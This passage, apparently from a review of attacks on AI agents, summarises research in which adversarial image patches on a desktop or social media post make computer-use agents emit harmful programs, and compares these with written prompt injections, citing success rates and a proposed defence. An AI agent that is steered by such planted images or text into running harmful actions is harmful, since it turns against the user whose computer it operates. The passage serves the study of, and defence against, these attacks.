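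### Patches on a computer screen

*MIP against Agent* (Aichberger, Paren and colleagues, 2025) attacks agents that operate a whole Windows computer. The attacker perturbs about one-seventh of the screen, either part of the desktop background or an image in a social media post, so that the agent outputs a harmful program when it takes a screenshot. One test program exhausted the computer's memory, and the other opened a pornographic website. The agents used open Llama 3.2 models, and the attacker had their weights.

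A patch optimised for one request and one screen always worked with that pair, and often with other requests, but never on a different screen. Aichberger and colleagues then optimised patches over 12 requests and 12 screens, much as expectation over transformation averages over camera views. The table gives the range of success rates for these patches. The middle column is for a model that always chooses the most likely next word, and the last is for one that samples words according to their probabilities.

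| Test | Most likely word | Sampled words |
|---|---|---|
| New requests and screens | 100% | 75–90% |
| Also a new program for labelling screen elements | 40–98% | 24–71% |
| New screens, reached after several steps of a harmless task | 42–67% | 38–45% |

One patch optimised for three models succeeded at least 92 per cent of the time on each, but failed on a fourth model from the same Llama family. An attacker therefore needs to know which models their victims' agents might use and have the weights of each. Aichberger and colleagues reply that, with hundreds of millions of users, even a success rate of one in a million would compromise hundreds of computers. This is true if agents become that common and many of them use open models.

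They suggest a separate check that compares the user's request with the next action. This check receives no images, so a patch could not affect it directly. They did not test this defence.

### Pixels or written instructions?

For agents built on private models, plain written instructions look like a greater threat than adversarial images. In Wu and colleagues' comparison, text attacks succeeded at least twice as often as image attacks when the attacker did not have the weights of any component. Text is also far easier to produce, because it needs no gradients and no second model. Aichberger and colleagues cite other work in which human-written instructions and misleading pop-up windows diverted agents.

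The main advantage of a perturbed image over a text instruction is that it is harder to notice. A user or a filter can read a suspicious instruction, while a product photo with faint noise looks innocent and its owner can deny having altered it. The patches' success rates also show that pixels can be at least as dangerous as text when an agent uses an open model.

These figures come from models released in 2023 and 2024, so they are a poor guide to the agents of 2026. The captioner attack succeeded on 67 per cent of tasks with GPT-4V but on only 31 per cent with its successor, GPT-4o, perhaps because OpenAI had trained the newer model to give less weight to untrusted instructions. The finding that text attacks work better than pixel attacks may last longer, since it is still difficult to make adversarial images that transfer to an unknown model, but better training against written instructions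 could reverse it.
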